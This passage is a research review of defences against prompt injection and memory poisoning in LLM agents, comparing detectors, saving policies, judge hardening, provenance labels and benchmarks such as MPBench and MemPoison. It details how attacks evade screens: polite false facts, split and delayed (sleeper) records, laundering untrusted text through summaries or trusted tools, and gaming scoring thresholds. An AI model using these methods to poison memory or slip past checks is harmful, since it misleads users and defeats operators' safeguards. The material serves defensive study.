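The two screens that flagged 42.8% of NotInject both use DeBERTa, a small language model, and probably don't count as separate results. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) ran LLM Guard with the ProtectAI classifier, and the nearly identical figures here suggest that Karunanidhi did too. Both screens flagged only about 4% of ordinary text, so the much higher rate applies to harmless text with trigger words.

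The language-model judges caught more direct attacks than the classifiers and raised far fewer false alarms than the DeBERTa screens. The plain Claude judge caught 233 of the 250 indirect attacks, compared with 208 for the full Aegis pipeline using the same model, and flagged no more harmless text. Aegis may give the model different instructions or require more confidence before flagging a text, which could explain the gap.

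The results for each stage show why a single recall figure can mislead. Input validation caught nothing, the secrets detector caught 155 indirect attacks (62%), the fixed rules added none, and the language model caught another 53. The secrets detector was reacting to text that looked like passwords or keys in attacks that tried to steal data. This could stop a real theft, but an indirect attack without such text would get through the three stages before the language model.

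Before the language-model stage, all detections of direct attacks came from the fixed rules, which caught the same 14.4% as the simple patterns. The language model raised this to 74.1% but also raised the false positive rate on NotInject from 1.5% to 3.5%. The paper's abstract pairs the full pipeline's 83.2% recall on indirect attacks with the 1.5% false positive rate of the first three stages, but no version of Aegis achieved both.

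The first three stages take tens of microseconds per text, while the DeBERTa classifiers take about 200 milliseconds. Karunanidhi therefore suggests running the early stages on every record and using the language model only on records that need it. But Aegis sends every record from an untrusted or unknown source to the model, so this saves little time on web pages and outside emails.

The attackers in these tests did not adapt their texts to the screen. Karunanidhi planned but did not complete a test in which they did. He also found that Aegis refused none of 360 false memories written as plain statements, so its recall on injections doesn't carry over to every kind of poisoning.

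### Quiet attacks in MPBench

Dash and colleagues organised MPBench around their four routes into memory. An agent may obey an explicit command, write an automatic summary, follow a standing policy of saving relevant information, or turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, called a skill.

The benchmark has 3,240 attack cases in six classes. Strong-signal attacks contain commands, conditions or conspicuous repetition. Weak-signal attacks look like ordinary information. The table shows how often each class reached memory in two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B:

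| Attack class | Signal | What the source contains | Stored by OpenClaw (%) | Stored by Hermes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Strong | A command to store something | 18.25 | 42.67 |
| Conditional command | Strong | A command that waits for a user's reply | 67.89 | 76.00 |
| Repetition | Strong | One claim in several wordings | 45.10 | 85.17 |
| False fact | Weak | A plausible policy or user preference | 8.33 | 64.50 |
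| False precedent | Weak | An invented account of a past task | 31.67 | 73.33 |
| Harmful skill | Weak | A task with one harmful step | Not applicable | 58.33 |

OpenClaw rarely stored false facts, but Hermes stored most of them. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to Hermes's looser policy on what to save. Hermes can also revise its own skills, and it treats each error-free run as evidence that the skill works. A harmful step that causes no error may therefore become harder to remove.

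Dash and colleagues then tested four existing defences against prompt injection. PIGuard is a small classifier that Li, Liu and others trained with the method from *InjecGuard*. CommandSans and DataFilter try to clean the text, and PromptArmor asks a large language model to find injected instructions. Dash and colleagues also retrained or adapted three of the four defences for memory poisoning, and measured false alarms on harmless cases.

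| Defence | Strong-signal attacks caught (%) | Weak-signal attacks caught (%) | Harmless cases flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.67 | 18.34 | 0.33 |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48.33 | 46.66 | 5.33 |
| DataFilter | 28.86 | 10.74 | 53.33 |
| CommandSans | 68.33 | 28.34 | 45.00 |
| CommandSans, retrained | 72.78 | 43.33 | 8.67 |
| PromptArmor | 84.44 | 42.50 | 1.00 |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74.45 | 42.34 | 2.67 |

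PromptArmor did best without changes, but its recall on weak-signal attacks was only half its recall on strong-signal ones. Its overall recall was 67.67%, which implies that about 60% of the test attacks had strong signals. Against an attacker who avoids commands, its recall would be closer to 42%.

Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining brought no meaningful improvement, which seems too pessimistic about PIGuard. After retraining, it caught 47% of weak-signal attacks, up from 18%, although it also flagged many more harmless cases. But one language model generated all the cases from templates, so the retrained classifier may have learned patterns specific to that model or those templates and could do worse on attacks written by people.

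Dash and colleagues argue that a false but plausible policy looks legitimate to a screen that examines only the incoming text. The screen can detect the problem by comparing the proposed memory with what the agent has permission to store and do. For example, an agent that summarises travel pages may have no reason to learn a login procedure from one of them, even if the page describes it politely.

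### A policy for saving memories

Torres and colleagues tested a screen that checks a record's consequences. They wrote 16 scenarios in which an attacker sends emails or calendar invitations to an office assistant with long-term memory, and ran them on five memory systems with four language models. Without a defence, the attack text reached memory about 98% of the time and changed the assistant's behaviour about 60% of the time.

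Each attack came in a commanding version and a politer one that made false statements or requests. PromptArmor, running on GPT-5.4-mini, detected 85% of the commanding texts but only 6% of the polite ones. It tended to treat an authoritative tone as evidence of an injection. DataFilter detected none of either kind.

The defence has a saving policy with three levels. At the first level, a language model decides only whether the information might be useful later. This is poor protection, because a false address for a colleague looks useful. With GPT-5.4-mini, this level let through about 97% of the polite attacks.

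At the second level, the model gives the record four scores between 0 and 1, and ordinary program code combines them:

usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The system stores the record if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. The type score is 1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.5 for a preference, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. The origin score is 1 for the user, 0.8 for an internal message, 0.5 for a client, 0.2 for an untrusted sender and 0 for an unknown source.

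An instruction from an untrusted sender has a vulnerability score of 0.8 (1 × 0.8), so the system rejects it. But a workflow from the same sender scores only 0.56, and a changed email address scores 0.08. Contact information can never score above 0.1, so the vulnerability rule can't stop the attack that Torres and colleagues use to illustrate their method, in which an email gives a false new address for a colleague. This may be one reason the second level still let through 70–84% of attacks with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

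The third level uses a checklist on which higher scores are safer:

- Vulnerability: could the record change the agent's behaviour or cause harm?
- Sensitivity: does it discuss or override sensitive data?
- Source trust: did it come from the user, a colleague, a client or a stranger?
- Contradiction: does it conflict with other memories?
- Instruction: does it inform the agent or direct it?
- Verifiability: can anyone check the claim?
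- Justification: does it have a clear future use?

The system rejects any record with a vulnerability score below 0.6. For the others, it calculates

final score = 0.6 × C + 0.4 × N

where C is the average of the sensitivity and source scores, and N is the average of the last four. It rejects a final score below 0.4, and passes the rest to a second model for another check. A stranger's record gets zero for source trust, but with full marks elsewhere it would still score 0.7. The vulnerability rule therefore has to catch most convincing attacks from outsiders.

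This level reduced the share of polite attacks that were stored to an average of 15% across GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, 77% were still stored, so a detailed checklist works only if the model can apply it. Adding a second screen at retrieval brought the success rate of the whole attack below 12% on average for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama.

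The contrast with PromptArmor suggests that detection depends on the question the model is asked as well as on the model. GPT-5.4-mini missed nearly all the polite texts when asked to look for injections, but did much better when asked whether a record could redirect messages or enable unauthorised actions. The checklist also gave it information about the source, so the wording of the question can't account for the whole improvement.

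A genuine change of address can also redirect messages, so the checklist might reject it. Torres and colleagues tested usefulness on a simulated working week that included changed meetings and contact details. With the A-Mem memory system, a score for how closely answers matched the correct ones fell by no more than 0.04 on most models. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many genuine changes of address the policy rejected. Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence.

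### When the attack addresses the judge

A model judge has to read the attacker's text, so that text can influence the judge as well as the agent. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes JudgeDeceiver, an attack that adds text to one of several answers to make the judge prefer that answer, while keeping the wording natural enough to avoid detection.

Developers can make the judge less likely to follow instructions in a suspicious text by separating that text from the judge's own instructions. In the contract tests, the researchers put each passage between markers and then asked the judge whether it contained text meant to manipulate an automated reader. The markers show the judge which words belong to the passage, but the judge still reads those words and may follow them.

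Giving the judge one record at a time also helps. The judge in *MemForm* reads up to four records in one request, with instructions to assess each separately. This saves model calls, but a malicious record could contain text meant to influence the decision about the others.

Restricting the judge's output limits the damage if an attacker fools it. The contract judge fills in a fixed form, and marks a passage as manipulative only if it meets both parts of a test. If the judge also has no tools and none of its writing enters memory, an attacker can't use it to send data or create a new record. *MemForm* stores a record only if the judge chooses to admit it with a confidence of at least 0.5. An attacker can still get a record stored by fooling the judge into giving that answer.

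Requiring a model to make several intermediate judgements may make it harder for an attacker to get a wrong verdict. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), the judge has to assess the text's intent and possible harm, then review its own reasoning before giving a verdict. On every model tested, this method scored higher on a combined measure of precision and recall than OpenAI Guardrails, which asks for a verdict directly. The two systems also use different instructions, so the extra steps may not explain the whole difference.

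Torres and colleagues apply the same idea in their third level, where program code turns the scores into a decision. The second model then checks for signs that the attacker influenced the first. It receives the scores and information about the source, but not the text of the record. If the first model gave a stranger's email a full score for source trust, the second can detect the contradiction. It would miss a false claim that left all the scores plausible. The source information has to come from the system itself, because a subject line or a sender's display name would let the attacker's words reach the second model.

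## Checking whether a statement is true and where it came from

A false statement can lead an agent to a wrong answer even if it contains no command, new destination or claim of authority. To reject it, a screen needs evidence about the world or about who made the statement, and the statement itself may not supply either.

### Three false records per question

Karunanidhi measured how much damage such statements can do to the memory system Aegis. He used a version of LongMemEval that hides the answer to each question among about 50 chat sessions. He stored each user-assistant exchange as a separate record and had Claude Sonnet 5 answer from the 15 records that the search ranked highest. The model's accuracy on a sample of 120 questions was 0.850.

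Karunanidhi then gave another model each question and its true answer. The model invented a plausible false answer and wrote three short chat exchanges that stated it. This added 360 false records, about 1.2% of the collection. For example, one user has 20 Spotify playlists, but in a planted exchange he asks how many he has and the assistant answers 15. Karunanidhi did not refine the wording to rank higher in the search or to get past the screen.

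Accuracy fell to 0.300. The Aegis screen, which had caught 83.2% of indirect injections, rejected none of the 360 records. When Karunanidhi loaded the full benchmark without an attack, the screen had rejected 109 of 124,462 genuine records because they contained text that looked like passwords.

The false records reused the wording of the questions, so the search found them easily. For every question, a false record ranked first, and on average false records filled three of the 15 places in the context (20%). An attacker who inserted only one record per question might do less damage, but that record would probably still rank near the top.

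The false records in the experiment looked like conversations between the user and the assistant, but their labels showed that they came from an untrusted channel. A web page has no obvious reason to produce a record of something the user said, so a screen could notice the mismatch without knowing how many playlists the user has. The mismatch would disappear if a summariser reduced the exchange to a statement that the user has 15 playlists. Karunanidhi wrote the records directly into memory, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would have chosen to store them.

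### What the text alone can settle

Karunanidhi argues that a better content screen would not have solved the problem. The screen could recognise the false number only if it already had the right one, and then the agent would not need the memory.

Suppose that one user has 15 playlists and another has 20, and the same sentence arrives for both, giving the number as 15. A screen that sees only the sentence must treat the two cases alike. It will either reject a true record or accept a false one. In general, for a text x,

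odds(false | x) = odds(false) × P(x | false) / P(x | true)

The last fraction compares how often false and true records have this wording. If it equals 1, the wording is no evidence of whether the statement is true. On texts like this, a screen's recall equals its false positive rate, so a screen that catches half of the false statements also rejects half of the true ones.

Content screening can catch some false statements. A record that lists four million playlists for the user is probably false, and a language model can use what it learned in training to reject many false claims about public facts. But an attacker who knows what is plausible can avoid detection by choosing a believable number, such as 15 playlists.

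### When a record conflicts with memory

In Karunanidhi's experiment, the memory also held the true answer, because the user had mentioned it in an earlier session. A screen that compared the new records with the old ones could have found the conflict between 15 and 20.

However, a user who deletes five playlists creates the same conflict. In 78 of LongMemEval's 500 questions, the answer depends on a fact that the user later updated, and Aegis answered 93.6% of these correctly before the attack. A screen that refused every record that conflicts with memory would leave the agent with the outdated answers.

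*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) uses a test from human memory research in which an established fact competes with a legitimate update and a later distraction. A reliable correction from the user can justify changing the fact, but a rumour should not. A fact the user has confirmed many times should also be harder to overwrite than one they mentioned once.

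Probability theory shows how much the source matters. Suppose the memory gives a 90% chance that the user has 20 playlists and a 10% chance that he has 15, so the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of 20. A new report of 15, from a source that is right with probability r, multiplies the odds in favour of 15 by r/(1 − r). If the source is right 90% of the time, the odds become even, and if it is right half the time, they don't change.

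A report from a source that is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds of its claim by only 1.5, so one report of 15 lowers the probability that the answer is 20 from 90% to about 86%. Six independent reports of 15 multiply the odds by about 11.4, which makes 15 the more likely answer. If one attacker wrote all six, a system that treats them as independent will reach the wrong conclusion.

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tests this kind of updating in a memory system called Nous. On part of LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, Nous did no better than keeping the latest statement, because LoCoMo rarely contains contradictory claims from unreliable sources. On a benchmark with many contradictions, it did much better once it had an estimate of how reliable each observation was. That estimate came from words that express certainty or doubt, which an attacker can choose.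 To defend against poisoning, the paper proposes capping updates according to provenance, which an attacker can't change just by sounding certain.

The older record may also have less support than it seems to, because a summariser may have removed signs of doubt. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested one agent that approves expenses and another that grants staff access. When the memory held an outdated budget or clearance level that was too high, the agents approved requests they should have refused. Adding a note of uncertainty to the record did not prevent this. A screen that compares new statements with such a record may block a genuine correction to an old mistake.

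### Evidence from outside the text

The most direct way to check a statement is to compare it with a trusted record. A company's list of approved suppliers can show whether ABC Travel Support is its emergency provider, and the music service's records can show how many playlists an account has.

A second source can help if it is independent of the first. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, requires the two sources to have separate cryptographic identities, different administrators and no shared source of data. A company's supplier register and a confirmation from the bank would qualify.

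Louck tested what happens when an attacker takes over trusted sources. A rule that required two sources blocked a false value when only one was compromised. When the attacker controlled two sources that shared an upstream supplier, a system that only counted sources accepted the false value in 67% of cases, while one that checked for the shared supplier never accepted it. Both systems accepted it in 67% of cases when the two compromised sources were independent. Requiring a third source stopped the attack, but fewer true facts will have three independent sources.

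Users can confirm preferences that no database contains, though they may not remember details such as how many playlists they have. Asking them about every record would be tiresome, so a system needs a policy for when to ask. Louck ties each approval to one exact action. If the user approves a payment, the approval covers that payee and amount, works only once and becomes invalid if either changes. A memory system could similarly show the user the exact sentence it plans to store. If the user approved only a vague description, such as "an update to travel details", the stored sentence could still name a false provider.

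### Whether the source supports the record

Some errors can be detected without outside evidence because the agent introduces them when it writes the record. If a conversation gives Alice's graduation year as 2012 but the agent records 2015, comparing the record with the conversation reveals the mistake.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, automate this comparison. A language model reads the candidate record and its source, then rates from 0 to 1 how strongly the source supports the record. The system repeats the request K times and averages the ratings:

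support = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

It commits the record if the average is at least 0.7. With the recommended K of 5, ratings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 average 0.74, so the record passes.

Zhang and Li tested the method on three collections with equal numbers of true and false facts. MemContam has 1,000 of each, drawn from short artificial texts. For LoCoMo-Contam and MSC-Contam, the researchers took 50 and 41 facts from existing collections of long conversations and changed one detail in each to make a false version. These are the results with the model Qwen2.5-32B. The last column follows from the other two, since each test had as many false facts as true ones:

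| Test | False facts among those accepted (%) | True facts rejected (%) | False facts accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemContam | 1.2 | 0 | 1 |
| LoCoMo-Contam | 34.1 | 42 | 30 |
| MSC-Contam | 36.7 | 7 | 54 |

MemContam was an easy test because the same family of models wrote and judged the texts, and some of the false facts contained an obvious contradiction. Zhang and Li treat the result as an upper bound.

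In the two conversation tests, the researchers placed the true facts in memory beforehand, and the gate compared each new claim with what it retrieved. It still rejected 42% of the true facts in LoCoMo-Contam, and 32–48% with three other models. Zhang and Li explain that the gate requires explicit support, while the conversations often imply these facts or spread them over many turns. This doesn't fully explain the result, because an explicit version of each fact was already in memory.

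The percentages may not be shares of individual records either. For comparison, Zhang and Li ran a gate that accepted 60% of records at random. It should have rejected about 40% of the true facts, but it rejected only 10% and 17% in the conversation tests. Perhaps each test remark produced several records, and the researchers counted the remark as accepted if any of those records was accepted.

On MemContam, asking the question ten times instead of once added at most about two percentage points to the share of accepted facts that were true. A model that misreads a source once will probably misread it the same way again. A faster version uses the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" in a single pass. It matched or beat the repeated ratings on the short artificial texts, but did worse on LoCoMo-Contam with every model.

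Checking a record against its source measures *faithfulness*, and a record can be faithful to a false source. The web page in Faizan's example names ABC Travel Support as the official emergency provider, so ConsistencyGate should give a record of that claim a high score. Zhang and Li designed the gate to catch an agent's own mistakes, and warn that users may mistake its approval for proof that a fact is true.

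A faithfulness check still helps against poisoning when the summariser distorts the source. But if the gate compares a claim with memory instead of with the claim's source, as in the conversation tests, it may also reject a genuine update.

### What a provenance label shows

A provenance label can identify who is responsible for a statement, even if a screen can't determine whether it is true. Aegis assigns each record a trust level before it is committed, based on the channel it arrived through. Text the user types gets at least the "internal" level, while web pages, tool results and records from other agents are "untrusted". A program that writes a record may give it a lower trust level than the program's own, but not a higher one.

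A system can label a record's source automatically because it doesn't need to know whether the record is true. The label therefore doesn't prove that the record is true. For example, a user may misremember his own clearance level while an unknown website gives the correct one.

*MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark of memory poisoning, counts it as a failure when an agent lets a record override a more authoritative source, even if the record is accurate. This rule is sensible because an agent that accepts a supplier's correct new bank details from an unverified email would have accepted false ones in the same way.

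### How an untrusted origin can disappear

A label showing where a statement came from is useful only if it stays with the statement at every step from the source to the memory record. Louck calls any change that hides an untrusted origin *laundering*. The simplest case is an agent's summary of an outside page.

Trusted tools can also launder text. If an agent sends a paragraph from the attacker's page to a reliable translation service, the translation comes from a trusted program, but the attacker still controls its meaning. Louck also includes manufactured corroboration, in which an attacker plants several records that agree with each other, as in FARMA.

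He defines the weakness formally. Let D(x) be the authority that a system gives to record x, with three levels in the order untrusted < agent < trusted. The system is *malleable* if an attacker can use summaries, tools or repetition to turn x into another record, τ(x), such that

D(τ(x)) > D(x)

without approval from the user or from enough trusted sources. Louck argues that any system is malleable if it decides authority from a record's text, or from a link to its source that the system works out from that text.

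His own design, TMA-NM, ties each record's authority to its origin when the system writes it. A record from an untrusted source, or anything the agent derives from it, can't justify a consequential action such as a payment, a change of settings or the release of data. Before such an action, the system identifies the value that matters, such as the payee. If an untrusted record supplied that value, the action requires confirmation from two independent trusted sources or a new approval from the user.

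This is demanding in practice. The system must identify each channel by something an attacker can't copy, such as a tool's digital signature, because an attacker can fake a name in the text. It must also track everything the agent used to write each record. Because it can't track data inside a tool, it treats the tool's output as untrusted if any input was. This rule is safe but broad. An agent that reads one web page might end up with a whole session of notes it can't act on.

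Louck used a program to check every reachable state of a small model with three memory slots, up to two sessions and a threshold of two trusted sources. The design's security rule held in all 3,270 states but failed when he switched off origin binding. He also checked that no single step breaks the rule, and argues by hand that the result extends to any number of records and sessions.

The proof assumes that the system labels every channel correctly. It also defines a system as secure if it never takes a consequential action based on records of untrusted origin without the required approvals. The model allows only actions that meet this condition, so this design was very likely to pass and any system that ignores origin was very likely to fail. The proof can rule out some gaps in the logic, but it is not evidence that a real agent will track origins correctly.

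Louck also ran experiments on eight models, including GPT-5-chat and Claude Opus 4.1. Content scoring trusts a value if any record supporting it looks harmless or if two records agree. Ancestry tracking looks for a link to an untrusted source. Single-session flow control tracks untrusted data within a session but assumes that the stored memory is clean. The last column shows how often the agent acted on legitimate outside information that nobody had confirmed:

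| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded (%) | Laundered attacks that succeeded (%) | Unconfirmed legitimate actions carried out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| Content scoring | 0 | 68 | 100 |
| Ancestry tracking | 0 | 47 | 0 |
| Single-session flow control | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five allowed every legitimate action that had enough trusted confirmation. TMA-NM asks the user about the unconfirmed ones, so how often it interrupts the user depends on how often the agent relies on outside information. Louck wrote simplified versions of the rival defences himself, so the table is a better guide to general approaches than to actual products.

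He also tried to improve the content approach by having a language model score each record for malice and varying the threshold. Of the thresholds he tried that allowed every legitimate action, the strictest still let 25.9% of laundered attacks succeed. The only threshold that stopped all these attacks also blocked every legitimate action. The test had only 81 attacks and 27 legitimate cases, but the result fits the argument that a laundered record can look the same as an honest one.

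TMA-NM restricts what an agent does with a record, but it doesn't keep the record out of memory or answers. An assistant with this defence could still tell its user, based on such a record, that he has 15 playlists. Louck excludes such answers from the guarantee and suggests showing the user where the information came from.

### Signed records and their ancestry

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) combines digital signatures with tracking of each record's ancestry. Each user, agent or tool signs every record it writes with its own private key. The signature covers the text, the trust level and a list of *parents*, the earlier records that went into the new one. A separate log keeps a fingerprint of every record. Deleting a record adds an entry to the log instead of removing one, so an attacker can't rewrite the history unnoticed.

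Signatures prevent an outsider from adding a record in someone else's name or changing a record's label later. They don't prevent laundering, because an agent's signature on its own summary is genuine even if the page it summarized was poisoned. In tests by Ouyang and Hou, signatures alone stopped poisoned records from an unregistered writer, but not an attack modelled on MemoryGraft or a laundered summary. The full MemLineage system stopped all three.

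These tests used fixed behaviour for both attacker and agent, so they show that the mechanism works as designed but don't measure how often attacks succeed. In a small trial with a real model, GPT-5.3-codex carried out the attacker's action in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

To track ancestry, MemLineage gives each link between a parent p and a new record c a weight w from 0 to 1, an estimate of how much the parent influenced the record. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external sources, and a new record gets the least safe level among its influential parents:

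level(c) = max level(p), over parents p with w(p, c) > τ

The operator chooses the threshold τ. In the simplest setting, every record that the agent retrieved before writing has a weight of 1, so a summary always inherits the level of an untrusted source. A second language model can estimate the weights instead, which avoids restricting records that an untrusted source barely influenced.

When link weights are estimated, an untrusted origin can go undetected after several rewrites. If the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later one is 30% weaker, the weights are 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the record keeps its untrusted level through four rewrites and loses it at the fifth. MemLineage then treats the record as trusted, its default when no link exceeds the threshold.

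An attacker who knows this can try to keep the weight low by mixing his claim with trusted material. In one test, a weight of 0.20 was low enough for the attack to succeed. The attack also succeeded when the agent saved a record without listing its parent. Ouyang and Hou propose a stricter setting that blocks sensitive actions based on records with no listed parents. This stopped the attack in the second case, but also blocked one of their four harmless workflows, in which the user had directly asked the agent to remember to send an email.

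Louck's version of ancestry tracking also trusts a record by default when it can't establish the record's source. In a test with three models, attacks that used summaries to hide their origin succeeded 78% of the time. Changing the default to refusal stopped those attacks, but 74% of attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded. The system also blocked every legitimate action of unclear origin.

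MemLineage's simplest setting closely resembles Louck's rule, since both extend the restriction on untrusted text to everything the agent derives from it. The important difference is what happens when the system fails to record a parent.

Broad restrictions can block legitimate tasks, as Ouyang and Hou found in 13 cases where an agent had both trusted and untrusted information in its context, such as a genuine bill and an attacker's note. A rule that blocked sensitive actions whenever untrusted text was present stopped all 13 tasks. When the system instead checked the source of each value separately, it kept out every value from the attacker and still completed 9 of the tasks. For example, if the attacker's note changed the payee, the system could restore the payee from the bill. The researchers supplied the trusted labels themselves, but a real system would have to get them from banks, contact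 lists and similar sources.

### Why a correct label can fail at retrieval

Aegis uses its labels when it searches memory, by adding a bonus for trust to each record's similarity score. Leaving out terms for age and past usefulness, the formula is

score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust

where wₛ and wₜ are the weights for similarity and trust. The trust value is 0 for untrusted records and 0.7 for internal ones. If the two have similarities sᵤ and sᵢ, the internal record ranks higher when

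wₛsᵢ + 0.7wₜ > wₛsᵤ

Rearranging gives the largest advantage in similarity that the trust bonus can overcome:

sᵤ − sᵢ < 0.7wₜ / wₛ

Aegis originally shipped with a trust weight of 0.15 and a similarity weight of 0.60, so this margin was 0.7 × 0.15/0.60, or 0.175. In Karunanidhi's experiment, the false records were more similar to the questions than the genuine evidence by 0.32, so the bonus was too small to offset this gap. Accuracy was 0.317 with the bonus and 0.300 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

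Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45. The margin became 0.544, larger than the attacker's advantage, and a false record ranked first for only 2% of questions. Accuracy rose to 0.475, still far below the original 0.850.

In that experiment, only the false records were labeled untrusted, so Karunanidhi repeated it with harmless records making up about 94% of the untrusted ones. In the repeat, the higher trust weight raised accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700. But none of those harmless records contained an answer, so hiding them also removed distractions.

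But when he labelled the true evidence itself as untrusted and planted no false records, accuracy fell from 0.858 without the trust bonus to 0.0417 with it. The search did not return the evidence for any of the 120 questions, because each history contained enough internal records within the margin to fill all 15 places. The assistant usually said that it didn't know, which is better than giving a false answer but makes the memory nearly useless. Few real systems would have only untrusted evidence, but an agent that learns mostly from emails and web pages could fail to retrieve much of what it has stored.

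In Karunanidhi's first experiment, false records still filled 8.8% of the context at the higher weight, or about 1.3 of the 15 places, although he describes this weight as completely excluding untrusted records. The false records copied the wording of the questions, which gave them enough extra similarity to stay in the results. The honest evidence lacked this extra similarity, so the higher weight hid it more thoroughly than it hid the false records.

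He suggests limiting how many places untrusted records can take, instead of lowering their scores. This could keep some honest outside evidence available, but he has not tested it. The false records in his main experiment took only three of the 15 places, so a limit of three would have changed nothing. With a limit of one, the attacker's text would still have taken the only place open to honest outside evidence if it matched the question best.

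## Write-time checks compared on direct, split and delayed attacks

Researchers tested most of the defences described so far on different attacks, so the published results don't show which works best. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve defences on the same 1,227 cases, with ten language models and three designs of agent memory. Many of the cases use records that look harmless when an agent stores them.

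### Three kinds of attack

In 353 cases the attack is *direct*, meaning that a single record contains the harmful content. An example is a false notice that a company's production API, the service its programs call, has moved to a server the attacker controls.

In 253 cases the attack is *split* over several records. One record might list the company's two environments, another might describe the newer one as more responsive, and a third might give the newer one's address. The agent contacts the attacker's server only if it combines the records.

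The other 621 attacks are *delayed*. They use dormant records, such as a rule to copy only the end-of-month financial report to an outside address. Sleeper memory poisoning, which Pulipaka and colleagues studied, relies on a similar delay.

Each case starts with some true records, followed by an attack and a later task. The attack arrives through the user's input, a tool or another agent. Of the three memory designs, one stores whole passages, one stores separate facts, and one stores passages together with summaries. For each task, the search returns the three records that share the most words with the request.

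The *behavioural corruption rate* is the share of answers, given with the attack in play, that match what the attacker wanted:

corruption rate = answers matching the attacker's target / all answers in attacked runs

It therefore covers storage, retrieval and effect together. *Clean accuracy* is the share of correct answers when there is no attack.

Without a defence, the average corruption rate was 62.55%. GPT-4o had the lowest rate of the ten models, at 54.67%, and the newer GPT-5 had the highest, at 66.87%. The rate was highest for memories that stored whole passages (67.91%) and lowest for those that stored separate facts (56.58%), probably because splitting up a passage also splits up the attack it contains.

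These rates are probably somewhat too high. A program labels each answer by comparing its words with the correct answer and the attacker's. Two people checked a sample of these labels. The program had counted as corrupted all 193 answers that both people considered corrupted, but also 63 that both considered ambiguous. The same program scored every defence, so this error should matter less when comparing defences.

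### Two filters that compare a record with memory

Gao and colleagues wrote two simple filters of their own. The *consistency check* compares a candidate record x with each trusted record m already in memory:

r(x, m) = min(1, 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u)

Here a measures how much the wording of the two records overlaps, s indicates whether they give different destinations, such as web domains or email addresses, and u indicates whether the candidate contains update wording such as "replace" or "switch". The filter rejects the candidate if its highest r over all the trusted records exceeds 0.58.

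Suppose the memory holds a trusted record of the production API's address, and three new records arrive. All the inputs are invented:

| Record | Overlap (a) | Different destination (s) | Update wording (u) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False API migration | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | Reject |
| Genuine API migration | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.865 | Reject |
| Fragment with the attacker's address | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.53 | Admit |

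The genuine notice scores highest because it mentions the old address and so shares more words with the trusted record. A record that gives a different destination and uses update wording already has 0.55 points, so an overlap of 0.07 is enough to reject it. The filter will therefore reject almost any announcement that a service has moved, true or false.

A record with neither of these features can't score above 0.45. An attacker who falsely states that the user prefers a certain brand, and avoids update wording, will always get past the filter.

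The *novelty filter* looks for content that is unlike trusted memory:

r(x) = 0.55n + 0.25q + 0.20e

Here n is the share of the record's words that don't appear in trusted memory, q measures how new its destinations are, and e indicates suspicious signs of an outside source. The filter rejects records that score above 0.68. It compares words and named destinations, whereas Gowda's MEMSAD compares embeddings.

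If 40% of the words in the false migration notice are new and both q and e are 1, the score is 0.67, so the filter admits it. A record with no new destination and no outside markers can't score above 0.55, even if every word is new.

### Results by kind of attack

The *model judge* is a small language model, Qwen3-8B. It reads the candidate record, a label for its source and a shortened summary of the memory, then decides whether the record is safe and useful to store.

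*Source weighting* works at retrieval, multiplying each record's search score by a trust weight of 1.0 for the opening records, 0.7 for user input, 0.4 for tool results and 0.3 for messages from other agents. The combined defence uses the consistency check and the novelty filter before the commit and source weighting afterwards, so its results can't be attributed to write-time screening alone.

| Defence | All attacks (%) | Direct (%) | Split (%) | Delayed (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
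|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.55 | 45.37 | 51.73 | 76.72 | 94.40 |
| Perplexity filter | 58.64 | 50.49 | 45.18 | 68.75 | 61.28 |
| Source weighting | 52.42 | 43.70 | 17.04 | 71.79 | 93.98 |
| Novelty filter | 43.39 | 41.07 | 20.41 | 54.07 | 94.02 |
| Consistency check | 20.09 | 4.77 | 22.54 | 27.80 | 93.71 |
| Model judge | 17.84 | 12.11 | 22.42 | 19.23 | 93.81 |
| Combined defence | 10.70 | 3.94 | 11.64 | 14.16 | 93.77 |

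The perplexity filter reduced corruption by only four percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by a third. It increased corruption on direct attacks, perhaps because it removed true records that would have competed with the false one. A version that also measured how much a record differed from existing memory did far better, with 30.47% corruption and 93.15% clean accuracy.

The 1,227 cases belong to 373 families, and many are rewordings of each other. When Gao and colleagues weighted each family equally, the seven rows kept the same order. The corruption rate was then 9.08% for the combined defence, 14.48% for the model judge and 18.48% for the consistency check.

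The overall figures depend heavily on the mix of attacks, because just over half the cases are delayed. If all the attacks had been direct, the consistency check would have easily outperformed the model judge.

### Why the ranking changes

The consistency check did well on direct attacks because they usually try to overwrite trusted information. For example, a notice with a false API address contains update wording, and the address differs from the trusted one. The novelty filter barely helped because a false statement about a familiar subject uses mostly familiar words.

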